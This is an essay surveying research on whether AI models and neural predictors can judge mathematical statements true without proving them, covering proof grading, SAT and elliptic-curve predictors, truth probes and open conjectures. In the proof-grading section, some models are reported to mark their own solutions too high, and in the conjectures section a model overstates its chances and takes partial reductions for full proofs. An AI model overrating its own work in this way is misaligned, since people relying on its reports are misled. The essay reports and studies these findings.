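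On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human judges 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. Two human judges who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. Recall of official solutions doesn't seem to explain these results, because also giving eight models the official solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points.

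Models were usually worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and did better on every other model's proofs.

Some of the apparent skill may come from surface features. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a non-mathematical rule on the same 292 proofs. It marks a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it marks the proof correct if it contains a row of three hyphens, and incorrect if it doesn't. This rule was right 65% of the time, slightly better than GPT-4.1. It worked because the models were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts reached 75%.

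GPT-5 did worse on harder problems. Mahdavi and colleagues asked it to grade 48 attempts at the two hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national competition in which contestants write proofs. A much weaker model had written the attempts, and all 48 contained serious errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Taking a majority vote over five judgements did not fix this, nor did giving GPT-5 an official solution.

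An error rate of this size matters most when correct proofs are rare, as they are in research. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes 16 attempts by three AI systems at research-level problems. Mathematicians refereed the attempts and found only three correct. A judge that approved all three, and approved flawed proofs at the rate of seven in 48, would also approve about two of the other 13. About two in five of the proofs it approved would therefore be wrong.

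Newer models do better, though how much better depends on the test. For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team had three models grade proofs and compared their marks with the final marks from human reviewers. GPT-5.4's average marks for three sets of solutions were all within one percentage point of the reviewers' averages. The other two models marked too high, including on their own solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own solutions 85.7%, compared with 74.4% from the reviewers, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own 58.9%, compared with 47.0%. The reviewers could read the models' explanations before settling the final marks, which may have made the agreement look closer than it was.

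Ospanov, Feng and colleagues set a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026). They planted subtle errors in official solutions to the 2025 USAMO to make 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, then asked 20 models to mark them out of seven. No model agreed with the human experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The experts' marks were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Models' marks were closer to the experts' when the models first argued for each of the eight possible marks and then chose one.

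### A limit of budget, not of axioms

The statements in these experiments all have known proofs or refutations. The competition problems have official solutions, the new papers refute the false conjectures, and the program pairs passed cvc5's checks, which covered loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. None of the experiments includes a statement known to be independent of the axioms mathematicians use. The gap between the models' verdicts and their proofs therefore concerns what a model can prove within a budget, and Gödel's theorems are not relevant to it.

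The gap also narrows with feedback and in stronger models. Feedback raised Opus 5.5 from 54.5% to 97.5% on the program pairs, and GPT-6.1 Sol had hardly any gap even without it. Models released before the 2025 USAMO scored below 5% on it, whereas GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 competition. If the axioms had been the obstacle, neither feedback nor a stronger model working with the same axioms would have helped.

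A few cases remain in which a model seems to have the right verdict but no proof, even with help. In the clearest case, Qwen judged 194 of the 200 program pairs correctly but produced accepted proofs for only about half of them after feedback, so it must have judged more than 90 pairs correctly without ever proving them in the required format. This would be good evidence of recognition without proof, in the sense that concerns budgets, if the benchmark had contained inequivalent pairs and Qwen had rejected most of them.

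Even then, the natural explanation would be that Qwen had an informal argument it could not make precise, like a mathematician who sees roughly why a theorem holds but gets stuck writing out the details. To test whether a model can tell true statements from false ones without even a rough argument, researchers would have to prevent it from reasoning before it answers, or look for the verdict in its internal activity.

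## Trained predictors and signals inside models

Some programs answer mathematical questions but cannot write proofs. They take a list of numbers that represents a mathematical object and output an answer such as "this equation has infinitely many solutions". Their correct answers therefore can't come from a proof that they generated in words but didn't print.

To build such a predictor, researchers collect many cases that a slower method has already settled and set some aside for testing. A neural network with random initial settings assigns a probability to every possible answer for each remaining case. A training program then gradually adjusts the settings to make the right answers more probable. The researchers measure the trained network's accuracy on the cases they set aside. Because the slower method settled all of these cases, this accuracy is evidence about cases within that method's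 reach, not about cases nobody has been able to settle.

### Whether a formula can be satisfied

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained a network called NeuroSAT to tell whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values for its variables makes it true. This problem is NP-complete. Each formula was a list of conditions that all had to hold, and a conventional solver labelled it as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

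A random formula with many conditions per variable is almost never satisfiable, so a network could predict satisfiability well by counting conditions. Selsam and colleagues prevented this by generating formulas in pairs. They added random conditions until a formula became unsatisfiable, then made a satisfiable copy by negating one variable in the last condition. The two formulas differed in one place out of about a thousand, and exactly half of all the formulas were satisfiable.

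On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time, correctly classifying 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. At first it leaned weakly towards "unsatisfiable" on nearly every formula. On many of the satisfiable ones it then switched abruptly to "satisfiable" with high confidence, and its internal numbers for the variables split into two clusters. Setting the variables in one cluster to true and those in the other to false usually satisfied the formula. The researchers could extract a solution this way for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly all of those that NeuroSAT classified correctly.

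A solution proves that a formula is satisfiable, so when NeuroSAT answered "satisfiable" after finding one, it was not recognising a truth without proof. It answered "unsatisfiable" by default when it had found no solution, much as the simple guesser answers "true" until it sees a counterexample. This default was right about 78% of the time (96 out of every 123) because NeuroSAT usually found a solution when one existed, so finding none was evidence that there was none.

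NeuroSAT worked quite well on problems unlike those in its training. It solved 25% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when it ran for longer than in training, and under 10% when it didn't. It also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable graph problems (problems about networks of dots and lines, such as colouring) that had been translated into formulas.

The same design did even better on a different dataset, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. It classified all the test formulas correctly, but it seems to have done so by memorising the three contradictions, a less general method than the earlier network's. Selsam and colleagues did not expect it to recognise other contradictions.

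They also mention a version that comes closer to recognition without proof. It predicted, for each variable, whether any solution sets it to true and whether any sets it to false. Its predictions became reasonable within a few steps, with no sudden switch, but they say only that its accuracy was high and give no figures. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019) describes a practical use for imperfect predictions of this sort. A network guessed which variables were involved in a contradiction, and a conventional solver used the guesses to decide which variables to try first. With this help, the solver settled 10% more problems from a 2018 competition within the time limit. The solver still did all the proving, so a bad guess could only slow it down.

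### The rank of an elliptic curve

An elliptic curve is a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The equation y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two solutions in whole numbers or fractions, (0, 0) and (0, −1), while y² + y = x³ − x has infinitely many. A curve with finitely many such solutions, like the first, has rank 0. The second has rank 1, and a higher rank means, roughly, more solutions.

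"This elliptic curve has rank 0" is a Π1 statement, because a single solution of the right kind would refute it. No known method provably finds the rank of every elliptic curve. *Ranks of elliptic curves and deep neural networks* (2022) explains that computing a rank can be slow in practice, mainly because nobody knows how to find the solutions efficiently.

Predictors use numbers called a_p, one for each prime p, which are much easier to calculate. Each a_p is p minus the number of pairs (x, y), with x and y whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder on division by p. For y² + y = x³ − x and p = 11, there are 16 such pairs, so a₁₁ is 11 − 16 = −5. Curves of higher rank tend to have more of these pairs, so negative values are weak evidence of a higher rank.

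Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, report some of the newest results. They grouped curves by conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, and trained a separate network for each group. The possible ranks were 0 to 3, and rank 1 was always the commonest:

| Conductor | Share with rank 1 | Accuracy, primes below 10,000 | Accuracy, primes up to the largest conductor |
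|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 51.9% | 99.81% | 99.81% |
| 100,000–110,000 | 50.1% | 99.27% | 98.54% |
| 200,000–210,000 | 50.6% | 98.74% | 97.53% |
| 300,000–310,000 | 50.0% | 98.34% | 96.63% |

(The labels are "analytic" ranks. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture implies that these equal the ordinary ranks, and mathematicians have proved this for analytic ranks 0 and 1.)

These networks make a prediction for every curve, do far better than the base rate, and cannot produce a proof. They therefore recognise truths without proof, in the sense that concerns budgets. This evidence is clearer than that from the language-model experiments, but it covers a much narrower kind of statement.

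### Truths and correlated statistics

One could object that the networks don't recognise ranks and only compute a statistic correlated with them. Number theorists already had such a statistic, the Mestre–Nagao sum. It is the sum of (a_p log p)/p over all primes p up to some bound, divided by the logarithm of the bound. Mathematicians expect it to approach a value closely tied to the rank as the bound grows, and have long used such sums to find curves that may have a high rank.

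Bieri and colleagues measured how much a small change in each a_p would alter their networks' scores. Late in training, larger primes mattered less, in much the same way as in the Mestre–Nagao sum. This only partly explains the scores, because by then a weighted sum no longer approximated them well. The 2025 paper *Improving elliptic curve rank classification using multi-value and learned Mestre-Nagao sums* used networks to learn the weights of such a sum, and the learned weights classified ranks better than the traditional ones.

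Relying on a statistic doesn't disqualify a predictor, as long as there is a reason to expect the correlation to continue beyond the tested cases. The Miller–Rabin test relies on a statistic, and Rabin's theorem bounds its probability of error for every odd composite number. Number theory supplies a conjectural reason for the Mestre–Nagao sum, but there was no such reason for the three memorised contradictions.

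Sometimes a network relies on a simpler pattern than its accuracy suggests. *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves* (2025) reports surprisingly high accuracy in predicting a₉₇ from the values for smaller primes, and gives evidence that the networks achieved this partly by determining whether a₉₇ was odd or even. For some curves, a well-understood algebraic property makes a₉₇ and nearly all the other values even, so part of this success requires no deep insight into the curve.

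Each network was trained and tested on curves with similar conductors, so the table doesn't show how well rank prediction works outside the training range. The fall from 99.81% to 98.34% means the task gets harder for larger conductors, even when the network is trained on similar curves. Including more primes also reduced accuracy, although a larger set of primes carries more information. One possible reason is that the last network then had 26,800 inputs per curve and only about 29,000 training curves.

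### Murmurations

Yang-Hui He and colleagues noticed a new pattern while investigating why simple predictors of rank worked so well. One predictor gave each a_p a fixed weight and added up the results. It reached a precision of 96.1% on a set with equal numbers of rank 0 and rank 1 curves.

They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most from one curve to another. It uses no labels, yet the sum largely separated rank 0 from rank 1, and its weights rose and fell in waves as p increased. This led them to a very simple calculation. For each prime, they averaged a_p over all curves with similar conductors, separately for even and odd ranks. These are some of the averages for conductors from 200 to 400:

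| Prime | Even rank | Odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

The odd-rank average is clearly positive at p = 53, although one would expect it to stay negative because curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions for each prime. The waves keep their shape for larger conductors if one measures p as a fraction of the conductor, even though those averages involve entirely different curves. Yang-Hui He and colleagues called the pattern "murmurations", the word for flocks of starlings.

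Zubrilina (2023) gave the first proof, in *Murmurations*. It concerns modular forms, highly symmetric functions whose coefficients play the role of a_p. Each form has a level, which corresponds to the conductor, and a root number of +1 or −1, which for elliptic curves is thought to show whether the rank is even or odd. Zubrilina multiplied each form's coefficients by its root number, then averaged the results over forms whose levels are close together and not divisible by any square above 1. She gave an explicit formula for the waves that these averages approach.

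Her proof had gaps. Nelson, Ross and colleagues (2026) found in *On murmurations* that one of its main formulas was missing a factor, and they gave a corrected proof of the same theorem. The missing factor equals 1 for forms of weight 2, the kind that correspond to elliptic curves. They also proved a second result of hers without relying on the Riemann hypothesis, which she had assumed. Other mathematicians have proved similar formulas for further families. *Murmurations in the Depth Aspect for Maass and Modular Forms* (2026), for example, covers modular forms whose level is a power of an odd prime.

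None of this proves the original observation. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form of weight 2, but the forms that correspond to elliptic curves are a small subset of all weight 2 forms, and an average over all of them can hide how that subset behaves.

Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, came closer. They ordered the curves by the size of the coefficients in their equations, because hardly any statistical theorems are known for curves ordered by conductor. They conjectured a formula for the waves and proved a version in which whole numbers without small prime factors replace the primes. To get from the theorem to the conjecture, they used a random model of the primes, as in the heuristic argument for Goldbach's conjecture. The formula agrees well with data on many curves, but they think a proof for primes alone would be very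 difficult. In *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), Alex Cowan gives a result for primes that depends on several unproved conjectures.

*Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) refines one of Sawin and Sutherland's results by showing how short a range of whole numbers one can average over. That result covers all whole numbers rather than primes. According to Kumar, no one had yet proved a formula for the murmurations of elliptic curves as of November 2026.

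The machine contributed only a list of weights. People noticed the waves, chose the averages and formulated the conjecture. Yang-Hui He, one of the discoverers, wrote in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that "accuracy without interpretation is an oracle, and an oracle is not mathematics".

### From a prediction about knots to a theorem

In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with mathematicians, reached a complete proof by a more systematic route. Their method was to choose a possible relationship, generate data, train a network to predict one quantity from others, and identify which inputs the predictions depended on.

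In the knot-theory example, the network used measurements of the curved space around a knot to predict the knot's signature, a whole number that one can calculate from a drawing of the knot. Its success suggested an unknown connection between the measurements and the signature. Only a few measurements mattered much, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope. They conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by at most a constant multiple of the volume of the space, plus another constant.

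Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed counterexamples from specially chosen braids, then proved a corrected inequality that also accounts for how narrow the space gets. The network had detected a real connection, but its accuracy on ordinary knots did not reveal that there were exceptions.

### Directions that separate true from false

A language model may also contain a signal that works like a trained predictor. As the model reads a statement, it computes thousands of numbers at each layer. Researchers can train a probe, usually a weighted sum of these numbers, to give true statements higher scores than false ones. The weights define a direction in the model's internal activity. If researchers record the numbers before the model writes anything, the probe's scores can't depend on written reasoning, though they may still depend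 on calculation inside the layers.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Half the statements in each set were true. They measured how often a probe scored a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they got negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards. They seem to have detected whether a city and a country belong together. The same probes worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

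Arithmetic was harder. In a late layer, a probe could separate true from false sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but it did much worse with two operations and worse still with three. Training on two operations didn't help much, since the score on three stayed below 0.65. The signal weakened as the required calculation got longer, as one would expect if it depends on the model having worked out the answer. However, longer statements may be harder for other reasons too, and these are small models by current standards.

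A direction of this sort could develop without any ability to judge new mathematics. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. Telling true statements from false ones helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to make this distinction.

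The signal may also track what the model accepts, which can differ from what is true. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in the models' activity that separated opinions a model supported from those it opposed, on topics such as abortion. They then gave the models 1,000 sums, half correct. The main direction in the activity for these sums closely matched the one for opinions, with a correlation of 0.988 in Qwen2.5-14B.

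On another task, they compared how well the signal predicted a model's own answers and the correct ones. The statements were about alphabetical order, such as "a comes before b". In seven of eight models, the signal predicted the model's own answers better. These are three of the eight, on the scale where guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Predicting its own answers | Predicting the correct answers | Share of its answers that were correct |
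|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activity along the direction, its verdicts changed and its reasoning often changed to match. One model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h".

A probe that only predicts the model's answer provides no more evidence about a conjecture than asking the model. It would be wrong whenever the model is wrong, and its score could reflect opinions in the model's training data. Evidence that a model recognises truths it does not state would require a signal that is right more often than the model's own answers on new mathematical statements.

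In Qwen2.5 72B, an internal signal separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but only 78% of the model's answers were right. A bias towards answering "right" or "wrong" could explain much of this gap, because the measure of separation doesn't depend on the cutoff the model uses to choose between those answers. The statements were also about the order of the alphabet, which the model could easily have memorised.

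## Open conjectures: stated confidence and what the proofs showed

A model can't have memorised the answer to an open conjecture, because nobody has found it yet. Open conjectures therefore test judgement better than statements about cities or the alphabet do. Researchers can't check the model's verdict until someone finds a proof or a counterexample, but AI systems settled so many conjectures in 2026 that the wait was often short. They must also record the verdict beforehand, and studies so far have recorded only things that resemble one.

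### How sure a model was that it would succeed

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half had to be obscure and half moderately well known, and the model had to judge that it had at least an even chance of settling each one. On 12 August 2026, it estimated its probability of success on each conjecture, counting only a complete proof or a counterexample as success. It then worked on them until 1 September, with access to the literature and copies of itself acting as researchers and reviewers.

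Thirteen problems had to be dropped because eight already had solutions, three turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions, and the model had answered only badly worded versions of the other two. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 0.617, which amounts to predicting about 54 successes, but it solved nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
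|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. For example, it reduced the problem it had rated at 90% to some inequalities that it could not prove.

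The model's stated probabilities were better for ranking the problems. Khaitan and colleagues measured this by comparing pairs, as Poulis and colleagues did for their truth probes. They matched each solved problem with each unsolved one. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the solved problem had the higher stated probability, with ties counting as half. Nine successes and 78 failures make 702 pairs, and the model's AUROC was 0.714, equivalent to getting about 501 of them right.

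However, there were only nine successes, and they were not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, using a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance. The model solved only one of the better-known problems, and it had given that one the lowest score allowed, 0.50. There is also no record of how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, its ratings would have partly caused the successes they predicted.

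Even a perfect ranking would not have been evidence that the model could recognise truths. It stated its confidence that it would *settle* each conjecture, which is a different quantity from its credence that the conjecture was true. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a conjecture is true, and expects to succeed with probability 0.6 whichever way the answer goes. Its chance of settling the conjecture is

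0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

A model that assigned a 90% probability to the conjecture being false would give the same 0.6 rating. Among the nine successes, the model proved a conjectured identity it had rated 0.85 and refuted a conjectured bound it had rated 0.55. Neither rating indicated whether the conjecture would be proved or refuted.

No one appears to have published a study comparing a model's estimates of how likely open conjectures were to be true with what was later proved. The nearest substitute is a record of whether the model proved or disproved each conjecture.

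### Conjectures about whole-number sequences

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public, volunteer-edited database. Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier used an AI system to translate the conjectures into Lean. A model scored a point for proving a conjecture or its negation in Lean.

With $50 to spend on each conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100, with $200 each, Claude Fable 5 did best with 44%. Older models came close to it on the same budget, so the newer model explains only a few points of the rise. With $200, then, a model could settle many of the statements it "could not prove" with $50. Adamczewski found no sign of a plateau, and estimates that each tenfold increase in spending adds about ten percentage points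 to the share settled.

On the subset, the models proved about as many conjectures as they disproved. So for conjectures of this kind, a program that always printed "true" would have been correct about half the time.

Some of the disproofs show that appearances can be a poor guide. The number theorist Zhi-Wei Sun, who proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures, had suggested that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, 126 and so on (the binomial coefficients that count the ways to choose c things from 2c + 1). The claim fails for 800,322,180. Only 136 pairs from the list are small enough to use, and roughly one number in six of that size is a sum of two squares, so one would expect about two dozen pairs to work. That is a thin margin when hundreds of millions of numbers might fail. The comparable number for Goldbach's conjecture is about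 10¹⁵ at the limit of its checks.

Peter Bala had contributed many conjectures of another type, in which certain pairs of terms of a sequence leave the same remainder on division by a high power of a prime. Models proved at least nine of these and refuted one that looks much like the rest. The refuted conjecture implies that the difference between the terms at positions 7⁶ and 7⁵ is divisible by 7²⁵, but the highest power of 7 that divides it is 7²⁴. A system that judged conjectures by their similarity to one another would have called this one true too.

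The Lean statement may also differ from what the mathematician meant. One conjecture was that a sequence is defined for every positive n, but the Lean version included n = 0, and a model "refuted" it using that case. Such a mismatch can instead make a statement trivial to prove. A 2016 conjecture was that a sequence matches one shown in a figure in a paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a relabelled copy of the first, which made the claim true by definition.

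*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that models settled 160 of 492 statements across all runs. Within hours of Adamczewski announcing the results to a mailing list for enthusiasts, Antti Karttunen replied that a disproof concerning one sequence was certainly wrong, because the Lean version mixed up two other sequences. Adamczewski advises scepticism about any result that cost less than $5, because a mistranslated conjecture is usually easier to settle than the real one. That seems sensible, but it is a rule of thumb, and nobody has checked all 160 results.

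### A random sample of new conjectures

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, wanted to know what models do with ordinary conjectures rather than famous ones. They drew 200 papers at random from recent mathematics preprints on the server arXiv that contained a conjecture, and took one conjecture from each. Three models tried them in turn, and each later model worked only on what was left, with the earlier attempts to read:

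| Attempt | Model | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 |
| All | | 70 | 55 |

No expert refereed these proposed solutions. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each solution checked it, and 84% passed. A copy may well miss the same errors as the original, so the share that is correct could be lower.

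Models also judged how original the counterexamples were, and classed about 60% of the accepted ones from the first two attempts as off the shelf, meaning that any specialist would try them early on. Some were so simple that the authors can hardly have meant to include them, such as a network with a single point. In such cases a model could be right about the conjecture as printed but wrong about the one intended, as had happened with the two badly worded problems in geometric analysis. One of those problems allowed a parameter to be zero, so that the equation imposed no condition.

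Nine of the proofs may rely on recall, because they concerned conjectures that had been settled in later preprints and the first model could search the web. Three of the nine still included an argument of the model's own.

### What the choice of side reveals

In all these studies the model decided whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. If it had to choose before starting, its choice would be a rough prediction of whether the conjecture was true, and researchers could count how often it was right. But the results record only which search succeeded, not which outcome the model initially rated more likely. A model that finds a counterexample has derived the answer "false", but it may have rated "true" more likely until then.

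An AI system could also try both to prove a conjecture and to disprove it. Khaitan and colleagues describe attempts that included a search for counterexamples as well as a route to a proof. Jenne and colleagues told their first model not to assume a statement was true because someone had called it a conjecture.

Transcripts would show where a model started, and Epoch AI, the research group where Adamczewski works, publishes some for a different set of problems. But even the first move is weak evidence of belief, because it also depends on cost. Suppose a model gives a conjecture a 90% chance of being true, but a proof might cost $40 and a computer search through small cases costs 50 cents. It makes sense to run the search first, so the transcript would show the model looking for a counterexample to a statement it believed.

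Differences in effort probably also explain why counterexamples fell from 60% of the first model's proposals in the random sample to 35% of the third's. Shallow counterexamples take little effort to find, so they are found first. The few that the third model found were harder, and the reviewing models judged that five of the six needed a choice that wasn't obvious. The share of counterexamples among the settled conjectures therefore depends on how long people have been looking, and it can't be read as the share of all conjectures that are false.

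The preprint dataset includes one set of advance judgements, a language model's scores for how soon someone might solve each conjecture. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that were later proved and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, with a lot of overlap between the two groups. Like the scores in the study of geometric analysis, they are a weak signal of difficulty.

### How mathematicians' own beliefs fared in 2026

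People have been making judgements without proof for much longer, and several of the best known came due in 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved true, as most people expected. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, recalls it as something "everyone believed was true, yet nobody could prove". That is a slight exaggeration, since J. E. Littlewood, a leading expert on the subject, wrote in 1962 that he believed it to be false. But mathematicians did act on the belief. Yates mentions hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis and would have been pointless if it were false.

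Levent Alpöge's proof, made with Claude, also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code is 17 million lines long, which is less unusual for machine-written Lean than it sounds. Anthropic reports that Claude needed 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, which already had a human proof. The Riemann code builds directly only on Lean's standard mathematical library, so it has to include whatever else it uses. A much shorter version followed within days, which suggests that much of the length was not essential.

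The Lean and Mathlib communities took particular care to check that the code proved the right statement, which is where the sequence conjectures had gone wrong. They put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which number theorists had already vetted, in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Several programs then checked the proof. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided set theory can be trusted.

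Around the same time, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written by hand. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Everyone's confidence in the hypothesis did not help them judge the draft, because an invalid proof can have a true conclusion.

Three other beliefs fell:

- Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. More precisely, for any ε above 0 and all large enough n, the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + ε). OpenAI announced on 20 May that an AI system had disproved it. No single arrangement of points could have done this, since the conjecture concerns only large n, so a disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements.
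- The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to 1939, concerns maps given by polynomials. It claims that if such a map multiplies volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. On 19 July, Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5.
- In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n log n steps at best. OpenAI's results of 6 October include an algorithm that needs slightly fewer. David Harvey, who had helped to find the first n log n algorithm in 2019, wrote that month that people had widely believed the bound to be optimal.

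The last of these was wrong by only a very small margin. For the closely related Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a running time in which the power of log n is only just below 1, and Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm soon. But the belief was that even a small improvement was impossible.

Experts had not held all four beliefs equally firmly. They had long been divided on the Jacobian conjecture, and Arno van den Essen, a specialist, titled a 1997 paper *To believe or not to believe*. The evidence also differed. A random model of the primes supported the Riemann hypothesis with testable predictions, whereas the case for n log n was largely that decades of effort had produced nothing faster. I would trust the first kind of evidence more, though four cases are far too few to establish a rule.

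Mathematicians were also wrong about what anyone could prove. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, one of OpenAI's October results, was "complete science fiction". He doesn't mean that he had thought it was false. Experts can be right that a statement is true and badly wrong about how soon someone will prove it. Similarly, the model in the study of geometric analysis could be wrong about which problems it would solve without being wrong about which statements were true.

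### Why the famous cases mislead

Four celebrated problems, three of them refuted, might suggest that mathematicians' beliefs are usually wrong. They are a selected sample, because a refutation of something that everybody believed is bigger news than a proof of it. Larger collections give a different picture:

| Settled conjectures | Counterexamples or disproofs |
|---|---|
| AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems | about 20% |
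| Human results on the same problems over ten years | about 25% |
| OpenAI's 372 results of October 2026 | 21% |
| Subset of the sequence conjectures | about half |
| Random preprint conjectures (proposed results) | 56% |

The first two rows come from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The third row is the count by Leech and colleagues.

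Refutations are much rarer among the well-known problems, most likely because these have received more attention. Anyone who works on a famous conjecture tries the obvious counterexamples first, so it has survived thousands of such attempts. Most of the sequence conjectures have probably had few readers, and a conjecture in a new preprint may have been read only by its authors. The wording also matters, since famous conjectures no longer have loopholes like n = 0.

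A model that tends to answer "true" would therefore appear to judge famous problems well and obscure ones badly, even though its ability was the same on both. Another program could estimate how much attention each conjecture had received and adjust its credence to match. It would do better than one that applied the overall base rate to every conjecture, without using any of the mathematics.

The five rows also leave out conjectures that nobody has settled. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 open problems of Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. The best result they report is 3%, by GPT-6 Astra with $300 per problem. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68. The remaining 51 could be mostly true or mostly false, and the solved ones are a poor guide because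 proofs and counterexamples are not equally easy to find.

### Beliefs that models inherit

In early 2026, a language model that only repeated the expert opinion in its training data would have been right about the Riemann hypothesis and wrong about n log n multiplication. We learn more from a verdict that contradicts the literature and later turns out to be correct.

The mathematical literature may influence how a model judges even its own work. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, which failed but produced a new result about the zeta function. Claude was sceptical of the result at first, as one would expect from a system that had read many times how hard progress on the zeta function is. In this case the caution was misplaced.

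One way round the problem is not to tell the model what anyone believes. For *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) wrote five small conjectures in their own field, optimisation theory. They gave GPT-5 the questions and one or two background papers, but not their own guesses. On one question, GPT-5 derived a different guarantee from the one they had conjectured, and their check showed that their conjecture was false. GPT-5 could not have been repeating an opinion it had never seen. However, it reached its answer through a nearly correct proof, so even here it worked the answer out rather than recognising it without a proof.

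## Tests that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to rule out memory, a bias towards answering "true" and hidden derivation at once. Researchers would come closer by asking models about open conjectures before anyone settles them, large numbers whose factors only the examiner knows, or statements that a weak formal system cannot prove but a stronger one can.

### Credences registered in advance

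Researchers could collect open conjectures, ask a model how likely each one is to be true, and publish its answers with a date. Then they would wait for proofs and counterexamples. Because the model would answer before the conjectures were settled, it could not be recalling the results.

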